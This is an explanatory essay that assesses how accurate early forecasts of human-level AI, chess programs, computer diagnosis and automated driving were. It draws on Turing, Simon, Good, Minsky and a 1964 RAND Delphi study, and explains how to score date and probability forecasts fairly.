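# Early forecasts of human-level AI, self-driving cars and computer diagnosis: how accurate they were, and why narrow abilities were expected first

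## What was forecast and how a forecast is scored

Since the 1950s, researchers have forecast when machines would be as intelligent as people, and when they would do one skilled job, such as driving a car or diagnosing a patient. Many of the forecast dates have passed, so we can now ask how accurate the forecasts were. We can also ask why forecasters usually expected the single skills to arrive before general intelligence.

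Early forecasts of human-level AI and self-driving cars mostly gave dates that were too soon, often by decades. The record for diagnosis is more mixed, because computers matched doctors in tests on particular illnesses long before one worked without a doctor checking it. The usual argument for expecting narrow abilities first is that a machine able to do all the intellectual work people do could also diagnose and drive, so neither skill can come later than general intelligence. That follows only if the general machine and the narrow one must meet the same standard of success.

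*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI up to 2018. The paper also reports 19 surveys on the subject, the earliest from 1972.

### Narrow capability and human-level AI

A narrow capability is the ability to do one kind of task, such as driving or diagnosis, and does not imply ability at other tasks. Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly all the kinds of intellectual work that people do. Saying that forecasters predicted diagnosis "before" human-level AI means that they gave diagnosis an earlier arrival date, regardless of when they made the prediction.

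Forecasters have not agreed on what human-level AI would be. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) compares two researchers' answers to the same interviewer. Pei Wang meant a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, even if it behaves differently and can do different things. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when machines could do around 80% of human jobs as well as people or better. These events could be decades apart, and if the two men had given only a year, nobody would have known that they were predicting different things.

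Small changes in a question's wording also change the forecast date. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts about human-level performance in two ways. The median answer was 2061 for the year when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It was 2138, 77 years later, for the year when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. A forecast of human-level AI therefore has to be read together with the definition it uses.

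### Four milestones and one invented forecast

The date a machine acquires a skill depends on which milestone is used. Four milestones cover most of what forecasters seem to have meant. Demonstration means the machine works once, and parity means it matches skilled people in a test. Unsupervised service means it serves the public without a human checking each act, and widespread use means it does a large share of the work.

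A forecast's error, in years, is the predicted year minus the year the event happened. A negative error means the predicted date was too early, and a positive error means it was too late. Scoring an invented forecast such as "computers will diagnose disease by 1985" also requires deciding which event counts as computers diagnosing disease.

One demonstration is the equation that Warner, Toronto and colleagues derived in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*. It takes a patient's signs, symptoms and electrocardiogram findings and gives the probability of each congenital heart disease. *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*, by Toronto, Veasy and Warner, dates this work to 1961 and describes it as the first attempt to use an explicit probability theory in diagnosis.

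Computers reached parity with doctors soon afterwards, at least for acute abdominal pain. De Dombal, Leaper and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, compared a computer with doctors on 304 patients as the cases came in. The computer was right in 91.8% of cases, and the most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6%. Even this date is arguable, because Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964), in *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease*, had already claimed accuracy equal to that of an experienced specialist. If their claim is accepted, parity came eight years earlier.

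Unsupervised service took much longer. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the evidence behind that decision. The trial enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics, and the system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* defines an autonomous system as one that makes the diagnosis alone, with no human oversight. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, however, describes the system's job as screening, which picks out the patients who should see a specialist and leaves the final diagnosis to that specialist. The same article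 cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using the system. Even at that scale, it makes only a small share of the world's diagnoses.

| Milestone | Event in computer diagnosis | 1985 minus the year of the event | Verdict on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1961, congenital heart disease | +24 | 24 years too late |
| Parity | 1972, acute abdominal pain | +13 | 13 years too late |
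| Unsupervised service | 2018, diabetic retinopathy | −33 | 33 years too early |
| Widespread use | Not reached by the end of 2026 | −41 or worse | At least 41 years too early |

A defender of the forecast can also argue that "diagnose" can mean "help a doctor to diagnose". *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a mid-1980s study of a small computer system that aided doctors, covering eight centres, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. If that kind of help counts, 1985 looks about right. A critic can object that the first three events in the table each concern one group of conditions, whereas "disease" means whatever condition a patient comes in with, so even the 1961 demonstration does not count.

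In the last row of the table, the predicted year has passed and the event has not yet occurred. The forecast was too early by at least the gap between the predicted year and 2026, but the full error is still unknown. A forecast for a year after 2026 is open, because the event may still happen on time.

A forecast can also be open because people dispute whether the event has occurred, as they now do with human-level AI. The dispute matters less for old forecasts than for forecasts of dates still to come. A forecast of human-level AI by 1980 was 46 years too early if a machine of 2026 qualifies, and at least that if none does. For a forecast of 2035, the answer determines whether the forecast was too late or cannot be scored yet.

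### Dates, medians and probabilities

The subtraction works on any date, but it is not a fair score for every kind of forecast. A forecaster who names a single year may mean the year by which the event is more likely than not, or the year by which it is almost certain. AI Impacts found "predict" used in both senses. In the second sense, the event should usually happen before the named year, and that gap would not be a mistake.

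This problem is common to forecasting in general. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a very volatile asset price and had three imaginary forecasters predict it each day. One, the statistician, knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the mean. Another, the pessimist, forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. A forecaster minimizes expected absolute error by stating the median (the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below), which can be far from the mean in a lopsided distribution. Gneiting concludes that an evaluator has to tell forecasters in advance either how the score works or which kind of number to give, which nobody did for most of the people who put dates on AI.

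A median year, the year by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened, is clearer. Missing it by ten years in one case shows very little. The test needs many forecasts, about half of which should prove too early and half too late. A panel's median year is the one that half of the answers fall before and half after. The same test is reasonable if each member gave an as-likely-as-not year. If the members gave bare dates, the median describes the spread of opinion among them, and reading it as a 50% probability requires an extra assumption. Panels can be large. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

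Alexander applied the half-and-half test to the 2016 survey, which also covered 32 specific tasks such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. About six years later, he counted six median years that had proved too early and six that had proved too late. Scoring a list before all its dates have passed can catch some errors earlier than others, so this balance may change. All six of the years that proved too late were for tasks that the experts had dated to 2026 and that machines had done by 2022. Nine other tasks with the same date were still undone when he graded the list, and any that machines have not done by the end of 2026 will count as too early.

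A simulation by Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, shows how badly it can mislead to score only the events that have already happened. They simulated 10,000 products that fail after about six months on average, and several forecasters who predict when each will fail. One forecaster has the best information and uses it correctly, while another has the same information but always predicts too early. If the evaluator checks after four months and scores only the products that have already failed, about 21% of them, the forecaster who predicts too early gets the better score. Judging AI forecasts only on events that have happened gives the same advantage to people who name early dates.

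The remedy is to keep every forecast in the count and to treat any year beyond the checking date as if it were the checking date. With F for the forecast year and E for the year of the event, the size of the error as it stands at the end of 2026 is

|min(F, 2026) − min(E, 2026)|

If computer diagnosis is not yet in widespread use, a forecast of 1985 is off by at least 41 years, and the table lists this minimum error. A forecast of 2040 has an error of zero because that year has not arrived. Taggart and colleagues prove that this kind of scoring is fair to forecasts of medians and other percentiles, but that no fair equivalent exists for forecasts of the mean.

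A forecast that gives the probability of an event by a certain year needs a different test, because it has no predicted date to compare with the actual one. The standard measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened by that year and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose someone in 1965 had given a 70% chance that computers would diagnose disease by 1985. The score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the milestone is parity, and (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49, if it is unsupervised service. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. A single outcome cannot show whether 70% was right, but about 70% of a large set of such forecasts should come true.

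Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and found that most gave no probability or other statement of confidence. Most also had no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people from the same year, so it is hard to tell an impressive success from an easy one.

### Bold quotations and vague wording

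The forecasts that people still quote are not a fair sample of those that researchers made. In one of the most familiar, a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that Minsky denied having said this, and that other researchers complained that Darrach had invented quotations and described things he never saw. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong. Minsky later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that success might take from four to four hundred years, although Muehlhauser could not find him saying so before 1981.

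Cautious forecasts from the same period get much less attention. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider expected a period of partnership between people and computers before machines could do much important thinking alone. He estimated that this period would last perhaps 15 years, but acknowledged his uncertainty by adding that it might be 10 or 500.

Published predictions are biased toward early dates even before anyone chooses which ones to quote. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the others probably won't, so a collector will probably record only the early predictions. Even explicit disagreement can go unrecorded. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet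 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but one dataset recorded the bet only as a prediction by Kurzweil.

AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimated, very roughly, that selective quotation changes the median prediction by less than a decade. The estimate is probably rougher still for the 1960s, since Muehlhauser knew of only one expert survey on human-level AI from before 2005. A related bias may be larger. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this makes predictions earlier by roughly decades. Better quotation would not remove this bias, because the optimists did hold those views. Selective quotation is a good reason to read old forecasts in context, but on these figures its effect is too small to explain an error of forty years.

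Vaguely worded forecasts are hard to score. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else, so the forecast can be scored as right or wrong depending on how the scorer reads it.

Panels of judges have the same trouble. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reviews a later study in which eight experts rated the list. On their average ratings, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate, but the judges differed greatly in how many they counted as accurate and agreed least on the ambiguous ones. It is also unclear how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote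 that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected nearly all the innovations to arrive, which would make them hugely overconfident, but he allows that they may have meant something weaker.

According to *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), many forecasters prefer words because they think numbers would make their forecasts look more precise than they are. Words give the scorer a lot of freedom, and the scorer is sometimes the forecaster. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu discusses Kurzweil's claim to have been right on 86% of 147 predictions. Of these, 115 supposedly came true and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12 the rate falls to 78%, and that still relies on a favourable reading of the other 115.

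The best way to score a forecast fairly is to choose the milestone from the forecaster's own words before looking up what happened. If those words fit more than one milestone, as "diagnose disease" does, it is fairest to report the error for each.

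## Predictions of human-level machines, 1950 to 1970

Alan Turing, Herbert Simon, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky made most of the early forecasts of human-level AI that people still quote. Nearly all of their forecasts with a clear date were too early, with errors ranging from about 25 years to nearly 50. The four men were predicting different things. Turing's best-known forecast was about five minutes of conversation, while Good's later ones were about a machine that would outthink everyone alive.

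### Turing's five-minute conversation

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The machine would therefore have to fool interrogators at least 30% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed at random. He put the computer's storage capacity at about a billion binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes), some 6,000 times that of the machine then running at Manchester.

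Turing presented this as a conjecture, and argued that conjectures are useful because they suggest lines of research. He may also have wanted to provoke. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to a later edition of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought Turing intended the essay more as propaganda than as philosophy.

The clearest test of Turing's forecast came 75 years later, when Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with a five-minute limit in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports about 1,000 of these games with 284 participants. The researchers told GPT-4.5, a language model made by OpenAI, to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. Interrogators took it for the human in 73% of its games and were right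 in only 27%. If 2025 counts as the year the forecast came true, Turing's date was 25 years too early.

A machine arguably passed Turing's test earlier, in 2014. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) describes an event that year whose organisers relied on Turing's 70% figure to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its mistakes. If that result counts, Turing's forecast was only 14 years too early.

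Turing's threshold was also quite low. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak program. Interrogators took ELIZA for the human in 23% of games, and in 27% among participants recruited online. Such a simple program came within three percentage points of Turing's threshold in the online group, so reaching that threshold is weak evidence of general intelligence.

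The 70% figure was a prediction, and Temtsin and colleagues argue that people often mistake it for the pass mark. In their reading, a machine passes if it fools interrogators as often as a man pretending to be a woman does. They ran 37 games of each kind with no time limit. Interrogators correctly identified the language model GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of its games, but told the man from the woman in only 16 of theirs.

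Temtsin and colleagues suggest that machines passed in other studies because the time limits were short, but in their own data the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. Jones and Bergen also ran 15-minute games, in which interrogators took the newer GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time. The instructions given to the model may matter more. GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games without the instructions about personality, and Temtsin and colleagues told the older model they tested to answer in formal language. The 1950 forecast specified five minutes of questioning and at most a 70% chance of a correct identification, so results from a stricter test do not affect how accurate it was.

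The accuracy of Turing's second forecast depends on how strict the test is. Temtsin and colleagues quote him as saying in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a BBC radio discussion, that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to pass his test. If GPT-4.5 passed, this forecast was at least 27 years too late, but if no machine has yet passed, it is still open. Turing had a higher standard in mind than he did for his forecast two years earlier, which is why he went from a date that was too early to one that may prove too late.

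Neither forecast is quite about human-level AI as defined here. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of Jones and Bergen's games, and mostly made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test may measure how humanlike a machine seems more than how intelligent it is. Turing also made a broader prediction in 1950: by the end of the century, one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". In 2026 people still dispute the claim that machines think, so that prediction was at least 26 years too early.

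### Simon on chess and on all human work

Herbert Simon was an economist and one of the founders of AI research. In a 1957 talk quoted by Muehlhauser, he said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This forecast has no score because Simon gave no date. Muehlhauser infers that he meant the next few decades, because the other predictions in the talk had a ten-year horizon. One was that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. This prediction is also hard to score, because Simon did not say which critics or how many.

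Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. Deep Blue never held the title, but Simon surely meant beating the player who did.

Simon's chess forecast was wrong by a factor of four, even though chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and he knew the field well. He underestimated how long it would take to solve a precisely defined problem, so the vagueness of "intelligence" cannot be the whole reason that his broader forecasts failed.

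In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote this sentence alone, but in the surrounding passage Simon expected comparative advantage to decide how people and machines would divide the work. Suppose a machine keeps accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and lays bricks twice as fast. Its time is worth far more on the accounts, so people may still lay the bricks.

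Simon thought people would have their greatest comparative advantage in work that needs flexible handling of rough physical surroundings. This included some manual jobs and the control of some machinery, such as earth-moving equipment. He also listed some kinds of problem solving and services that depend on meeting people face to face.

Muehlhauser thinks the full passage makes it unclear whether Simon was forecasting human-level AI. The answer depends on how human-level AI is defined. Simon did not predict machines that would do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is the definition used in one question of the 2016 expert survey. But comparative advantage can give people work even when machines can do everything, so it does not weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do. No machine in 2026 can do all the work that people do, especially if manual work counts,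 so the date of 1980 was at least 46 years too early.

The passage also shows that Simon did not expect every narrow application to come before general ability. Operating an earth-mover is a narrow skill, much like driving a car, yet he expected people to keep doing it after machines could do any work. In terms of the four milestones, he was distinguishing what a machine could be made to do from widespread use.

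He predicted that machines would master chess before they reached general ability, and he was right about the order. His dates of 1967 for chess and 1980 for general ability were 13 years apart, but the actual gap is at least 29 years and still growing.

### Good's moving dates and Minsky's generation

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, made four forecasts in eleven years, all of which Muehlhauser quotes. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. That put it in 1979, with a range of about 1972 to 1989. He expected such a machine to design a better one, which would start an "explosion" of progress and leave people with no need to work.

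Good's guess applied only if the machine arrived within the next hundred years, which he thought was "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Suppose he put that chance at 60%, and thought that if the machine came within the century, it was as likely as not to come by 1979. Then he gave only a 30% chance of seeing it by 1979, so its absence by then was not surprising. His range is harder to defend, because he seems to have been quite sure that if the machine came within the century, it would come within about 30 years.

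In 1962 Good dropped the condition and named a single year, 1978. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. He therefore thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, and one with the young Newton's only slightly more than that. People could then educate it and ask it to design its successor. He estimated the cost at around $500 million, within a factor of ten, but gave no margin of error for the date.

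Good's later forecasts were about an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. In 1970 he gave a date of about 1994, plus or minus ten years. No machine met this definition by 2004, the end of that range. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, his central date became 16 years later, though the more demanding definition may explain part of the change.

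In 1961 Marvin Minsky, who later led AI research at MIT, made a more cautious forecast than his reputation suggests. He said that within our lifetime machines "may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon agreed. Because he said "may", the forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong. Even if he had said "will", it would have allowed 55 years, since Minsky died in 2016.

He was much bolder in 1967. Within a generation, he wrote, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. It is debatable whether the language models of the 2020s meet this description. If they do, the forecast was around 30 years too early, and if they do not, it was too early by at least that much.

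| Forecast | Event | Years forecast | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Interrogators are right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | About 50 | 75 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer beats the world chess champion | 10 | 40 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work that people do | 20 | At least 66 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines design their successors and take on the hardest problems in science | 16 | At least 64 |
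| Minsky, 1967 | Few kinds of intellectual work are beyond machines | 25 to 30 | About 55 or more |
| Good, 1970 | A machine far surpasses the cleverest person | 24 | At least 56 |

Turing allowed the most time and came closest. His event took about one and a half times as long as he expected, while the other events took roughly twice as long as expected or more. He also chose one of the easier events in the table, so his greater accuracy does not prove that he understood the difficulty better.

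### The quotation in *Life*

The boldest forecast usually credited to Minsky appeared in Brad Darrach's 1970 *Life* article, though Minsky denied making it. According to the forecast, within three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and a few months later it would be a genius. If Minsky did say this, his prediction was at least 48 years too early.

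In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that the quotation was "made up". Histories of AI cited by Muehlhauser report that he had already written a long rebuttal when the article came out, although Muehlhauser had not found a copy.

Other parts of the article give reason to distrust Darrach. He was writing about Shakey, a mobile robot in California, and misspelled its name throughout. He described watching it hurry from office to office, but Bert Raphael, a researcher who spent a lot of time with him, said the team was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything. Darrach also claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor.

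Darrach reported that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable a little hopeful and commonly asked for 15 years instead. This is weak evidence of opinion in the field because, like the main quotation, it depends on Darrach's reporting.

Minsky's later claim to have shared McCarthy's caution is not fully reliable either. Muehlhauser could find no cautious statement from McCarthy before 1977, when McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and might take five to 500 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had started his Stanford laboratory in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Both men may have become more cautious after the early work disappointed them.

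The *Life* quotation is best left out of Minsky's record. This makes little difference to the overall picture, because the forecast he published in 1967 was also decades too early, and nobody disputes that he wrote it.

### Why they expected quick success

One reason was that the first generation of researchers believed a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, as the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983. Researchers thought they could find these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else, and then apply them to other problems. If they were right, a champion chess program would be most of the way to general intelligence, and it would be reasonable for Simon to predict only a short gap between the two. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also objected that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play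 chess badly. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 supports their objection, because its success at chess did not carry over to other intellectual work.

According to a history by Harvey Newquist that Muehlhauser cites, researchers also at first regarded their ignorance of how people think as a minor problem that a few years' work would solve. In 1955, McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. Their plan depended heavily on solving this problem, because they proposed to work from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, including language and abstraction.

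Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, argue that this confidence looked reasonable at the time. The organisers had a record of getting useful results from simple models of hard problems. Computers could already do mathematics that had seemed to require exceptional people, and there was no obvious reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder. Researchers only later recognised what they now call Moravec's paradox, the finding that computers often do well at things people find hard and badly at things people find easy, such as seeing and moving. Simon's 1960 remarks about rough physical surroundings come close to the point about easy things.

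There were grounds for doubt even in 1955. The first successes might have come from the easiest problems, and critics later used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a simple program's success was a first step towards a generally intelligent one. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had a memory of 73,728 bits, so anyone who thought a machine like that could be intelligent had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary. Turing had assumed something similar in 1950. He put the brain's storage at between ten billion and a million billion binary digits, but believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking, so he expected a billion to be enough for his game. That was still more than 13,000 times the memory of the IBM 701.

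### The sceptics

Some well-placed people at the time expected slower progress. J.C.R. Licklider, the psychologist who in 1960 forecast a long partnership between people and computers, took his main date from an Air Force study group. The group estimated that machines working alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Simon gave the same year for a far more ambitious goal, machines capable of any work. Almost no outcome could have proved Licklider's forecast of the partnership wrong, because he allowed five years to develop it and 10 to 500 years to use it, which would put its end anywhere from 1975 to 2465.

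Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, gave no date for human-level AI. In a 1961 panel discussion he accepted that a computer could in principle imitate a brain, but only if someone could describe the brain exactly, which nobody could. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which large groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described function.

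In 1963 Shannon wrote that good translation would need some notion of what the words mean. He did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells within the next decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He thought machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it happened at all. These judgements have held up well. GPT-4.5 uses methods descended from those networks, and its abilities are spread over a vast number of simple units, much as Shannon suggested. It runs on digital chips, though, so the way people program computers has changed more than the basic kind of machine.

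John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, lectured at the same 1961 meeting and said he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his picture of the field was static and "almost completely false", and Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. Minsky then said that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Minsky also offered to bet that a 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

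The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* came out in 1965. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. This is his impression, and he does not work through the arguments. He also notes that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Read literally, many of those claims would also apply to today's systems, so the narrower reading has proved more accurate. Few AI researchers answered the report, and those who did often misrepresented it.

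The librarian Mortimer Taube made a weaker case for scepticism in 1961. He argued that machine intelligence conflicted with Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing had already replied to this objection in 1950 by pointing out that nobody had shown human minds to be free of similar limits. Taube was right to doubt the optimists, but his argument gave no good reason to expect slow progress.

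All this was less obvious in the 1960s than it may seem now. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question then for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he could well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have come closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce.

It is also unclear how many researchers were optimists. Most early publications on AI gave no date, and people who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Until 67 computer scientists were polled on the question in 1972, the evidence consists almost entirely of what a few prominent people chose to say.

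## Expert panels that dated diagnosis, driving and intelligence, 1964 to 1973

Simon, Good and Minsky each gave a personal opinion, which people remember largely because of who held it. A few studies from the same period surveyed groups of experts instead. The most useful is a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that advised the US military, because one of its panels forecast dates for diagnosis, driving and performance on an intelligence test. The panel expected a computer to interpret medical symptoms first, then to score above 150 on IQ tests, and then to drive cars on automated highways.

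The panel's dates for diagnosis and driving were too late if one working example is enough, but too early if the machine must work without supervision. Its date for the IQ tests was at least 30 years too early. Computer scientists polled in 1972 were much more cautious about general intelligence. Their median answer was 50 years, longer than most later surveys have given.

### How RAND questioned its experts

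RAND used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. They never meet, so a persuasive speaker cannot sway the others, and nobody has to defend a view in public after coming to doubt it.

The Delphi method was about ten years old by then. In an early trial, RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions production by a given amount. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) reports that the largest answer was at first about 100 times the smallest, but only about three times by the fifth questionnaire.

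Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) was the first study to apply the method to long-range forecasting. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 replied. The respondents formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the philosopher Carl Hempel. Engineers, physical scientists and mathematicians made up more than 60% of the total. The breakdown by profession has no entry for doctors, although the automation panel had to estimate a date for automated medical diagnosis.

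Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart:

- In the first round, panellists suggested developments that they thought were possible.
- In the second, they divided 100% of probability among a series of future periods for each development. Gordon and Helmer used these figures to work out the year by which each person gave the development a 50% chance.
- In the third, panellists learned where the group agreed and could object. For the unsettled items they gave the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50% and the year by which it would reach 90%. Anyone whose date was unusually early or late had to give a reason.
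- In the fourth, they saw the majority view and the minority's reasons, and gave final dates.

Gordon and Helmer reported each result as a median and two quartiles, with the middle half of the answers falling between the quartiles. The panellists gave dates by which they thought an event had a 50% chance of happening, so these medians are clearer than most early forecasts.

The panels were small, and their membership changed between rounds. A panel returned 14.5 questionnaires per round on average, and the automation panel returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 in its four rounds. Gordon and Helmer give the percentages of people who answered one, two, three or all four questionnaires, which imply that 26 people served on the automation panel at some point, with 11 answering only once and four answering every time. When the median moved between rounds, new members may have been as much the cause as people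 changing their minds.

Gordon and Helmer also rewrote many items between rounds to make them less ambiguous, which could change the median date considerably. The science panel's median for the popular use of drugs to control personality was 2050. It became 2000 after they narrowed the item to non-narcotic drugs that produce specific changes, and 1983 after another small revision. The median moved 67 years in three rounds, nearly as much as the 77-year gap that Grace found between two wordings in 2016.

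### Agreement and accuracy

The rounds brought the panellists' answers closer together. For a typical repeated question, the gap between the quartiles shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. The automation panel converged least, and its typical gap shrank only to 73%.

Closer agreement is valuable only if the group is also closer to the truth, and the early evidence on this was mixed. Brown describes a 1964 experiment in which RAND staff answered factual questions of the kind found in an almanac. One group answered four times and saw feedback, while a control group answered twice without any. Brown measured the error on each question as

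|log(x/T)|

where x is the group's median answer and T is the true one, so that an answer twice the true figure counts the same as an answer half of it. The group with feedback reached closer agreement, but its answers were no more accurate than those of the control group.

A second experiment was more favourable to the Delphi method. Robert Campbell split two graduate seminars on business forecasting into halves and asked the students to predict 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966. The students who used Delphi did better than those who discussed their forecasts freely. But the forecasts in both experiments could be checked almost at once, so they provide little evidence of how well a panel can forecast 25 years ahead.

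Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of the questions in their study were ambiguous, that panellists had to answer outside their expertise, and that some items asked for a single date for a gradual change. They also accepted part of the complaint that medians are unfair to people with unusual views, who may turn out to be right. The method is supposed to give these people a chance to persuade the rest, and Gordon and Helmer thought they should have pressed harder for reasons.

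### Diagnosis, an IQ test and automated highways

The automation panel's final list orders 25 developments by median date. Automated interpretation of medical symptoms is 14th, a machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests is 18th, and "automated highways and adaptive automobile autopilots" is 21st.

The median for the IQ machine was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. A later tabulation of the study gives medians of 1985 for diagnosis and 2002 for automated highways. Both dates are consistent with what Gordon and Helmer wrote. They placed diagnosis between automatic decision-making in management (median 1979) and the IQ machine, and automated highways before a direct link between the human brain and a computer (median 2010). They also left automated highways out of their sketch of the world in 2000 but included them in the one for 2100.

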